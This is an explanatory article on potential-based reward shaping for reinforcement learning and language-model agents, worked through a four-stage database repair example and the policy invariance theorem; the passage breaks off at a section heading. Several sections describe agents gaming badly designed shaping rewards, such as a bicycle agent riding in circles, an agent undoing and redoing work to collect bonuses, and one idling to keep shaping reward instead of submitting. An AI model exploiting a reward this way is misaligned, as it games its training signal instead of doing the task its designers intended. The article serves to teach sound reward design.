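# Potential-based reward shaping with progress functions, and when rewarding partial progress helps

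## Sparse rewards and how agents learn from them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many tasks have a natural reward only at the end, such as when a robot has put a cup on the shelf or a coding agent's program passes its tests. Researchers call these rewards sparse. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, usually for getting closer to completion. The technique is old, but it matters more now that language models work as agents, issuing commands and reading the results over dozens of steps. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness of open models on long tasks to a lack of training data and of a working training recipe, and counts sparse rewards among the main obstacles.

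### A repair task in four stages

Suppose an agent has to turn six months of damaged sales records into a clean database. It must remove duplicate records, make product names consistent across files, load the sales into the database, and compute the monthly totals, in that order, because each stage builds on the one before. A careless command can destroy the work of the latest stage. The agent ends the attempt by submitting, and it then gets a reward of 1 if all four stages are complete and 0 otherwise. This is the task's own reward, called the outcome reward. It arrives only at the end and depends only on whether the agent completed the task.

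One of the 1,170 training tasks that Hu and colleagues built is a real version of this example. The agent must turn six months of messy data into a clean retail database and submit it. In one set of eight attempts, one produced a complete database but never submitted it, so it received an outcome reward of 0, the same as the other seven.

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the number of completed stages, from 0 to 4. The agent has three *actions*: repair, which completes the next stage; undo, which destroys the latest completed stage; and submit. Repair does nothing when all four stages are complete, and undo does nothing when none are. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, called a *rollout* when the policy being trained produces it.

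When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For agents that use tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats the model's whole response in one turn as a single action. The repair task also treats each whole response as one action.

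The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

If γ = 0.9 and the agent follows the best policy, it repairs until all four stages are complete and then submits. With four stages complete, submitting gives a reward of 1 immediately, so the value of that state is 1. With three complete, the reward is one step further away, so the value is 0.9. At the start, the value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Q gives the value of each action in a state. With three stages complete, repairing has a value of 0.9. Undoing has a value of 0.729, because it takes a step and leaves the agent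 in a state with a value of 0.81. Submitting has a value of 0.

With unlimited time, an agent has a reason to prefer repairing to undoing only when γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the final submission has any value, so neither repairing nor undoing has any. At γ = 1, the two are equally valuable because the agent can always redo what it undid. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the same effect on a short row of squares with a reward at one end, where only the intermediate setting, γ = 0.9, favours the shortest path. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language model training uses γ = 1. This is mathematically sound because episodes have finite length, and in practice a limit on turns gives the agent a reason to avoid wasted steps anyway.

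### Two difficulties with a reward at the end

An agent may never receive the outcome reward at all, which is the problem of *exploration*. An agent that picks among the three actions at random, with no limit on steps, makes a successful submission in one attempt out of 55. If the task had eight stages instead of four, the figure would be one in 2,584. Yang and colleagues describe this general pattern for reasoning tasks, where the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the chain. Language models don't start from random behaviour, but Hu and colleagues still put the success rate of an open model without further training at roughly one in ten or lower on long tasks.

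Suppose the agent does succeed, with the actions repair, repair, undo, repair, repair, repair, submit. The undo was a mistake, but the single reward of 1 at the end doesn't show that this step was worse than the others. Similarly, an agent that completes three stages without error and then submits too early gets 0, which doesn't separate its three good actions from the bad one. Working out which actions deserve the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*.

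Sparse rewards are harder to learn from when attempts are longer. Zhang reports that agent runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that runs in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If training gives a failed run a single score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The problem is still open. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes turning sparse outcomes into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge, particularly for decisions far from the end of a run.

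### Shaping rewards and progress functions

A *shaping reward* is an extra reward F that the designer adds to the task's own reward r at each step to give the agent something to learn from before its first success. The agent then trains on r + F. In the repair task, random attempts often make partial progress that F can reward. Half of them complete the first stage at some point, and one in five completes the second.

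The obvious way to do this is to give the agent a reward of 1/4 whenever it completes a stage, but that can change which policy is best. Suppose γ = 0.9 again and the agent has completed all four stages. Submitting gives a reward of 1. Repeatedly undoing and redoing the last stage gives 1/4 every second step, for a discounted total of about 1.18, so the best policy under the new reward never submits. Murphy gives a football example in which a player rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly and forget about winning.

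A safer design starts from a *potential* Φ(s), a number meant to indicate how promising state s is. A *progress function* is a potential that measures how much of the task is complete, usually from 0 to 1. In the repair task, Φ takes the values 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. When the agent moves from s to s′, potential-based shaping adds the change in potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward, so the agent loses credit when it destroys work. This shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under conditions that Ng, Harada and Russell set out in 1999.

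For a database, Hu and colleagues compute progress with a program that compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results. A robot's camera images have no such results to compare against, so *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to predict the robot's progress. Its predictions should fall when the robot loses progress it had made.

A state's progress can differ greatly from its value, though the two are easy to confuse. The table below lists both for the repair task. The third column uses γ = 1, so a state's value there is the chance of eventual success.

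| Stages complete | Progress Φ | Value under the random policy (γ = 1) | Value under the best policy (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.036 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.091 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.236 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.618 | 1 |

The progress function Φ rises by the same amount at each stage, but the random agent's chance of success starts near zero and jumps most at the last stage. Under the best policy, the starting state is already worth two thirds as much as the final state. Φ equals 1 as soon as the files are complete, even if the agent never submits them, because it measures only the state of the files, not the agent's actions.

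### Learning values

One family of methods learns the action values and lets the policy follow from them: in each state, take the action with the highest Q. The classic member is *Q-learning*. After each step from state s to s′ by action a, with reward r, the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state, add up to a new estimate of the value of action a. The third term is the old estimate. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate α sets how far.

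Let every estimate start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent completes the repair without a detour. The four repairs don't change any estimates, since each earns 0 and leads to a state whose estimates are all 0. The last step raises the estimate for submitting a complete repair to 0.5. On a second such attempt, the fourth repair leads to a state with a positive estimate, so its own estimate rises to 0.225. Each further success raises the estimate for the repair one step earlier. If the agent learns only from direct successes like these, it needs five of them before its estimate for the first repair rises above 0.

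Until then the agent has no basis for choosing in the early states, so it needs some way to vary its actions. A common rule is to usually take the action with the highest estimated value, but to take a random one with a small probability ε. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores a separate value for each pair. The theorem only describes the limit, so an agent can satisfy its conditions and still wander for a very long time before the first reward.

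### Learning the policy directly

Most reinforcement learning on language models works differently. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters θ so as to make good actions more likely, following the gradient

∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The update pushes up each action's probability in proportion to its value, Q. The true Q is unknown, so the simplest method, REINFORCE, substitutes the return the agent got in that attempt. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, REINFORCE also reinforces every action in a successful attempt and makes no update after a failed one.

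The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. The probabilities of all actions always sum to 1, and for that reason the subtraction leaves the average gradient as it was. It can greatly reduce the noise. A natural baseline is the value of the state, and the difference is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

When the random agent has completed all four stages, the state's value is 0.62, again with γ = 1. Submitting is worth 1, an advantage of +0.38. Undoing leads to a state worth 0.24, an advantage of −0.38. Repairing has no effect, so its advantage is 0. Training now makes the agent more likely to submit and less likely to undo, giving it the step-by-step credit that the outcome reward lacked.

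To compute such advantages the learner needs V, and this is expensive. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the usual method for language models, a second network called a critic learns to estimate it. That critic is typically a full-sized language model, Yang and colleagues note, and doubles the memory that training requires. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For rollout i with reward Rᵢ,

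Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16 to train its reasoning model. Some variants change the formula, such as Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation to remove a bias (*Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Critic-free methods of this kind are now the default for language models, partly because it is easy to restart a model from the same prompt many times.

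This saving makes credit assignment less precise. Suppose eight rollouts attempt the repair task and one succeeds. The group mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. A rollout that completed three stages gets the same −0.38 as one that never completed the first. If all eight fail, the numerator of the advantage is 0 for every rollout, and the outcome reward produces no update.

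## The policy invariance theorem and the conditions it needs

### The bicycle and the reward loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no punishment on the rest.

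In the repair task, a bonus of 0.25 per completed stage with no charge for undoing sets the same trap. With γ = 0.99, an agent with three stages complete that repairs and undoes the fourth forever earns

0.25 (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.25 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 12.6

Submitting a complete database earns 1. The loop's lead is much larger than at γ = 0.9 because late laps now count almost as much as early ones.

A limit on turns restricts how many times the agent can repeat the loop, but doesn't remove the incentive to repeat it. With 40 turns and γ = 1, the best policy under this reward completes all four stages, undoes and redoes the last one 17 times, and submits on turn 39. It earns 6.25, while a policy that repairs and submits directly earns 2. Both policies complete the task, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would miss the problem.

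In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's failure in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20 by 20 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. They rewarded every move to the right or down, which are the moves that lead towards the goal. The agent got worse as training went on because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning the reward.

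If potential-based shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), replaces the bonus and γ is still 0.99, completing the fourth stage gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0.75 = 0.24. Undoing it gives a slightly larger penalty of 0.2575. If the agent with three stages complete loops forever, its shaping rewards add up to −0.75. If it repairs the last stage and submits, its total is 0.24, counting the outcome reward and a potential of zero after submission. Finishing is better than looping by 0.99, the same margin as in the original task, where finishing from this state is worth 0.99 and looping is worth 0.

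At γ = 1 the shaping rewards around a loop cancel exactly. With discounting they don't quite cancel, and individual steps of a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. Looping gives the agent no advantage over any other behaviour, but it can earn shaping reward, contrary to a common claim that Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

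### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures of this kind to shaping rewards that don't come from a potential. Their theorem concerns a *Markov decision process*, the standard formal model of a task, which combines the states, actions, rewards and discount factor with the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Choose any bounded potential Φ and train on r + F, where

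F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then every policy that is optimal for r + F is also optimal for r, and the reverse. Researchers call this property *policy invariance*.

One proof adds up the shaping rewards along a single attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both times it carries the same power of γ, so the two terms cancel. Only the ends remain:

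total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before it acts. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, setting Φ to zero at the end removes it. Either way, shaping changes the return of every attempt from the same starting state by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best.

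The table shows the cancellation for a direct repair with γ = 0.99. The last column discounts each reward back to the start.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First repair | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Second repair | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2450 | 0.2426 |
| Third repair | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2425 | 0.2377 |
| Fourth repair | 0.75 | 1 | 0.2400 | 0.2329 |
| Submit | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.9606 |

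The last column sums to 0, apart from rounding, because the starting potential is 0. The agent receives credit for each stage as it completes it and loses all of that credit when it submits. The outcome reward of 1 arrives on the same step, so the total reward for a successful submission step is 0. An agent that submits after three stages loses 0.75 on that step and receives no outcome reward.

This argument applies to each attempt separately, so it holds even if the agent can't observe the potential Φ. A program can compute Φ from hidden reference files, as Hu and colleagues' database checker does, without affecting the result.

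A second proof uses action values. The optimal action values of the original task satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of an action through the reward it brings and the value of the best action afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

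This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in the place of Q. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the action values of the shaped task are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. With three stages complete, repairing is worth 0.99 in the original task, undoing 0.97 and submitting 0. Shaping lowers each value by 0.75, to 0.24, 0.22 and −0.75, so the order of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same.

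Klassen lists two more assumptions that the proof needs at γ = 1: every policy must eventually reach an end state, and the potential there must be zero. The repair task fails the first because an agent could undo and redo forever, but a limit on turns fixes this by forcing every run to end.

Klassen also points out that the identity Q′ = Q − Φ holds for every policy, including bad ones. This matters because training rarely reaches the optimum. A policy within 0.05 of the best return in the shaped task is also within 0.05 of the best return in the original task.

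### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a shaping reward doesn't come from a potential, there is at least one task in which it changes the best policy. It may still be harmless in the task at hand.

Suppose two endless paths lead from the same state, with shaping rewards that add up to 3 and 2. In a task where the agent chooses between these paths, the task's own reward might favour the second by 0.5. Shaping reverses the choice, because the first path then leads by 0.5. A shaping reward therefore preserves the better choice in every such task only if all endless paths from a state have the same shaping total. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that the only bounded rewards with this property are those of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They compare such a reward to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed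 to move between two points doesn't depend on the route.

The original converse assumed that the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states. Jenner and colleagues show that the potential form is still the only safe one when the designer knows which transitions are impossible, as in a grid where the agent can't move diagonally. Their result requires that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have a separate action for reaching each.

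Some rewards that are not potential-based are also safe for particular tasks. If the repair task had no undo action, a bonus of 0.25 per completed stage would be harmless, because the agent could collect it only four times and the best policy would still repair everything and submit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, including some beyond potential-based shaping. But a designer has to know the task well to use these other changes, and a coding agent with command-line access can undo its work in more ways than anyone is likely to list in advance.

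### Why the potential must be zero at the end

When an episode ends in state s_T, shaping has added γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so the first term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with two end states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, the first shaped reward is larger, so the agent prefers the end state with an original reward of 0.

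The original theorem did not rule out this mistake. Grześ notes that Ng and colleagues left shaping rewards undefined for steps out of a goal state, which is reasonable because the agent takes no actions there. But the goal's potential still enters the reward for the step into the goal, so the potential has to be zero at the end of the episode. In earlier work Grześ had proposed setting the shaping reward on that last step to zero instead, but the agent's return then still includes the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on its actions.

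The repair task shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let γ = 1, and multiply the shaping reward by a weight λ that sets its size relative to the outcome reward. The agent has completed three stages. It can stop there safely or run a command that is the only way to complete the fourth. The command succeeds with probability p and otherwise destroys all the work.

By the outcome reward, stopping earns 0 and gambling earns p, so the agent should gamble however small p is. If the designer leaves the potential as it is at the end, the agent keeps the shaping reward it has collected. Stopping now earns 0.75λ. A successful gamble earns the outcome reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of λ, and a failed one earns 0, so gambling is worth p(1 + λ) on average. The agent prefers to stop whenever

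p < 0.75λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the agent stops unless the command works more than 37.5% of the time. A smaller weight lowers this threshold but never removes it. If the command works one time in ten, any λ above about 0.154 makes the agent stop. Early in training, when success is rare, even a modest weight can teach the agent to protect partial work that earns no outcome reward.

If the potential is zero after the episode ends, an agent that stops loses the 0.75λ it gained earlier, so its total is 0. A successful gamble totals 1 and a failed one totals 0, so the choice is again between an expected total of p for gambling and 0 for stopping.

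A designer might prefer the cautious agent's behavior, since a database with three stages repaired is better than a ruined one. In that case, the outcome reward doesn't describe what the designer wants and should itself give credit for partial work. Some training systems for language models deliberately keep the terminal potential because of how they compare rollouts, and so lose the guarantee of policy invariance.

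The condition also applies when time runs out. Grześ counts any state in which an attempt stops as terminal for that attempt, even if the agent could have continued from it. The same state keeps its normal potential in attempts that pass through it. Suppose a designer sets the potential to zero after a submission but not when the turn limit is reached, again with γ = 1 and λ = 1. An agent that completes the database and submits it earns 1 in total. One that completes it and then idles until the limit also earns 1, because it keeps its shaping reward. With any λ above 1, not submitting earns more.

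The one exception, shown by Grześ, is that without discounting, a terminal potential is harmless if it is the same for all end states, because it adds the same amount to every episode. With discounting, it adds γᵀ times its value, so a positive constant rewards the agent for ending the episode sooner.

Terminal states must also have zero potential in tasks with several agents. The guarantee there is that shaping does not change the *Nash equilibria*, which are the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Grześ gives the example of a two-step game in which two agents can end up with rewards of 10, 9 or −10. Giving the −10 outcome a large terminal potential creates a new equilibrium in which both agents act to reach that outcome.

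### The same discount factor in the task and in the shaping

The cancellation also requires the γ in the shaping reward to match the γ that the training algorithm applies to future rewards. Designers sometimes omit it and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a natural reward for progress. If the task discounts future rewards, the terms no longer cancel completely, and each visit to an intermediate state adds a discounted bonus proportional to (1 − γ)Φ. The agent then benefits from staying in states with high potential.

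Suppose all four stages of the repair task are complete, γ = 0.99, and the potential falls from 1 to 0 on submission. Submitting earns the outcome reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −1, for a total of 0. Choosing repair again has no effect and earns 0 each time under the plain difference, so idling forever is as good as submitting. If the designer doubles the potential, submitting totals −1 and idling is better. With the correct formula, each idle step gives a reward of −0.01 at the original scale, so idling forever has a discounted total of −1. Submitting is then better by 1, and this margin is the same at any scale.

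The opposite mistake is easy to make with language models, because most of their training uses γ = 1. Suppose a designer copies the shaping formula from an older system with γ = 0.99 but leaves the returns undiscounted. Each step spent in an intermediate state then subtracts 0.01 times that state's potential from the return. Consider an agent with three stages complete that could work for 50 more turns and then succeed with probability 0.3. Those turns would subtract about 0.375 in total, more than the 0.3 expected reward for continuing, so the agent would get a higher expected shaped return by giving up.

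Grześ gives another proof, which shows the role of γ by counting how often a policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. These discounted visits are conserved, so whatever leaves a state must have entered it or started there. When the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the task, the potentials of all states cancel out of the total shaping reward, leaving only those of the starting states. With a different shaping formula, cancellation would depend on the task's transition probabilities.

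### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a model that predicts progress usually improves as training goes on. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. If Φₖ is the potential in use at step k, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

This formula computes each state's potential when the agent arrives and reuses that value when the agent leaves, so the terms still cancel.

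Rescoring a state between arrival and departure breaks policy invariance. Suppose a progress model gives a state 0.6 when the agent arrives, and an update raises the score to 0.75 before the agent leaves. If the designer uses the new score for the departure, the agent loses 0.15 just for passing through. It would learn to avoid the states whose scores have risen. One way to prevent this is to update the model only between rollouts, which keeps the potential fixed during each one.

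Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to recompute shaping rewards in algorithms that store old steps and train on them repeatedly. The first updates only the potential of the arrival state and keeps the old one for the departure state, so the potentials no longer cancel. The second recomputes both with the current potential, which is sound at that moment because it is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. But the next update changes the rewards again, so the algorithm is solving a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well it learns from them.

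### Advice about actions

A potential scores states, whereas people often want to give advice about actions, such as checking a file before deleting it. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain, the agent has to correct for this by choosing the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

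Without the correction, advice can have the opposite of its intended effect. With three stages complete and γ = 0.99, repairing is worth 0.99 and undoing 0.97. Suppose a designer recommends repairing by giving it a potential of 0.5 and the other actions 0. The shaped value of repairing falls to 0.49 while that of undoing stays at 0.97, so an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value chooses to undo. A policy-gradient method that trains on the shaped returns needs a similar correction, because a baseline can remove only terms that don't depend on the action.

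Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to make this kind of advice easier to give. Their method accepts any reward as advice and learns an action-dependent potential from it during training, so that the shaping reward matches the advice on average. They argued that the agent needs no correction if the learned potential starts at zero.

Behboudian and colleagues found an error in that argument. The correction at any moment is the current potential, not the initial one, and the current potential doesn't stay at zero. They tested this on a grid of four squares with advice that led away from the goal. The agent using the published method never learned the best route, even with more exploration. When they added the current potential back, the agent learned that route.

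Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its action values from the task's reward, learns a separate set of values from the advice, and combines the two when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training, so the advice can't affect the final policy. Choosing how fast it should fall is difficult because the best speed depends on the quality of the advice. In the four-square experiment, the best setting removed bad advice ten times faster than good advice, but a designer who knew beforehand that the advice was bad would have little reason to use it.

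A fixed bonus for a type of action has no such guarantee. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) train a controller that decides when a language model should retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. They prove that a bonus for actions such as checking can change the best policy, since it may reward unnecessary checks. They also restate the invariance theorem for such agents, with a potential that may depend on the step number and must be zero at the last step. In their experiments, they use no shaping and train only on the quality of the final result.

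### Potentials that depend on history or on the policy

Many useful rewards depend on more than the current state. An exploration bonus, for instance, rewards the agent for visiting places it has rarely visited, so the same state earns a smaller reward on later visits. This is less of a problem for a language model. If the state includes the whole text so far, a score computed from that text is still a function of the state, and the original theorem applies.

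Other scores depend on training. A potential might, for example, be the current policy's estimated chance of success, which changes whenever training changes the policy. If the designer fixes the estimates before each batch of rollouts, the ordinary theorem holds within the batch. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the guarantee to training as a whole. Invariance in a larger process whose state includes everything the learner has stored doesn't imply that the best policies of the original task stay the same.

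*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a general condition for policy invariance in tasks that end. If an episode has N steps, then from step t onwards the shaping rewards add γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ to the return. The potential may depend on anything, as long as the expected value of this quantity doesn't depend on the action at step t. A zero terminal potential is one way to meet the condition, but both terms may also depend on the action if their dependence cancels out.

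This result leads to a way to correct an existing bonus. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step, which deducts everything it has collected, adjusted for discounting. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent repairing the database gets 0.1 each time it tries a new command. After twelve new commands it has collected 1.2, and the last step deducts 1.2. The bonus still affects learning along the way, but it adds up to zero over every attempt, so the agent gains no net reward from trying new commands for their own sake.

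The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on later actions. Most exploration bonuses satisfy this, though some that reward the agent for having many options open do not. Bahrpeyma reports that Forbes and colleagues removed the assumption in 2025 with a method that uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus at each step. The method's guarantee instead assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

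### Invariance and the speed of learning

The theorem identifies shaping rewards that leave the best policies unchanged, but it doesn't show that any of them speeds up learning. For example, suppose Φ falls from 1 when no stages are complete to 0 when all four are. Shaping then penalizes each repair and rewards each undo, yet the best policy is still to repair everything and submit. An agent would have to learn this during training while receiving immediate rewards for undoing repairs.

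Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, in Q-learning, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values, so its benefit depends on how good those initial values are.

Restoring invariance can also remove the benefit of shaping. When Behboudian and colleagues tested their corrected version of the learned-advice method with good advice, the agent found the best route, but more slowly than an agent with no advice. The correction used the latest potential, while earlier shaping rewards had used older values, and this mismatch discouraged the recommended moves.

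Forbes and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small grid world where the agent has 640 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They tested an exploration bonus at three sizes. Without a bonus, the agent needed 2.95 million training steps to converge. The largest bonus often changed the best policy and increased this to 6.07 million, while a repaired version of the bonus reduced it to 1.26 million. The smallest bonus rarely changed the best policy, and the agent converged faster with the original version than with the repaired one, in 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million.

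The repaired version in these comparisons also subtracts the average bonus from each step. Without that adjustment, the agent failed to converge at the two larger sizes and took about 635 of its 640 steps per attempt, no better than with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the large deduction at the end, which can temporarily teach the agent that states late in an attempt are bad, even though they are often closest to the goal. Strict shaping with a rising progress function follows the same pattern, giving small rewards for each completed stage and a large deduction on the last step.

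## How shaping speeds up or slows value-based learning

A potential's effect on learning speed depends on the learning algorithm. For Q-learning and other methods that store a table of value estimates, adding a potential has exactly the same effect as changing the estimates that the agent starts with.

### A potential as a set of starting values

Wiewiora compared two Q-learners in 2003. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none. If both learn from the same sequence of steps, each update changes their estimates by the same amount.

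The proof is by induction. Suppose the tables have changed equally so far, which is true before the first update. The second learner's estimates are then still exactly Φ(s) above the first's. For a step from s to s′, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ maxₐ′ [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

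Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so we can move it outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The next update therefore also changes both tables by the same amount.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. In any given state, their tables differ by the same amount for every action, so the comparison gives the same result. This covers the greedy, ε-greedy and softmax rules, the last of which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods such as Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. For a task with a table of states, he recommends adding the potential to the table's initial values instead of using shaping rewards.

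In the repair task with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, an unshaped agent needed five direct successes before its estimate for the first repair rose above 0. The table compares its estimates after one direct success with those of an agent shaped by the progress function.

| Action | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| First repair | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Second repair | 0 | 0.1 |
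| Third repair | 0 | 0.0875 |
| Fourth repair | 0 | 0.075 |
| Submit the complete database | 0.5 | 0 |

The shaped agent already prefers to repair in each of the first four states, and it would have learned this even if the attempt had failed later. Its estimate for submitting stays at 0 because the outcome reward of 1 and the deduction of 1 cancel. Submitting still becomes its preferred action once it has tried both alternatives in that state, because their estimates then fall below 0.

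### Good potentials and bad ones

Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function, V\*, as the potential. Shaping then lowers the value of every state to 0. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that the expected shaped reward for an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. With three stages of the repair complete, repairing earns 0, undoing earns −0.171 and submitting earns −0.9. The agent can therefore recognize a mistake from the next reward, without waiting for the attempt to end.

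The agent still has to try the actions in each state, because the potential scores states and does not rank the actions. The larger difficulty is that a designer who knew V\* would already have solved most of the task. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also argue for V\* as the potential, but warn that cutting off training attempts at a fixed length introduces a bias.

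A wrong potential gives the agent wrong estimates that it has to unlearn. The reversed potential, for example, falls from 1 to 0 as the agent completes the stages, so the agent behaves like an unshaped one that initially values an untouched database at 1. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, trying undo once lowers the estimate for undoing only to 0.995, because undoing has no effect there. Trying a repair once lowers the estimate for repairing to about 0.871, because it leads to a state with a lower starting value. The agent then prefers to undo, and each further undo lowers the estimate for undoing by half a percent. Apart from random exploration, the agent issues 27 more undo commands before it tries another repair.

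Value estimates that start too low can be worse than ones that start too high. If they are too low, the first action an agent tries may look better than all the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. Wiewiora cites earlier results that such an agent may need exponential time to reach a goal for the first time, while an agent that starts with estimates above the true values needs only polynomial time if actions have predictable effects.

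Experiments also show that a legitimate potential can make learning worse. *RECREG* (2026), which studies agents that must obey safety rules, derived one potential from the shortest path through a state machine. This potential made learning less stable, and the agent converged to a worse policy. With a different algorithm, the agent learned the safest possible policy but earned no reward.

The progress function in the repair task is also far from V\*, but it helps because every repair raises the potential enough. Early in learning, the differences in potential between neighbouring states can matter more than how closely the potential matches V\*.

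### Why adding a constant changes learning

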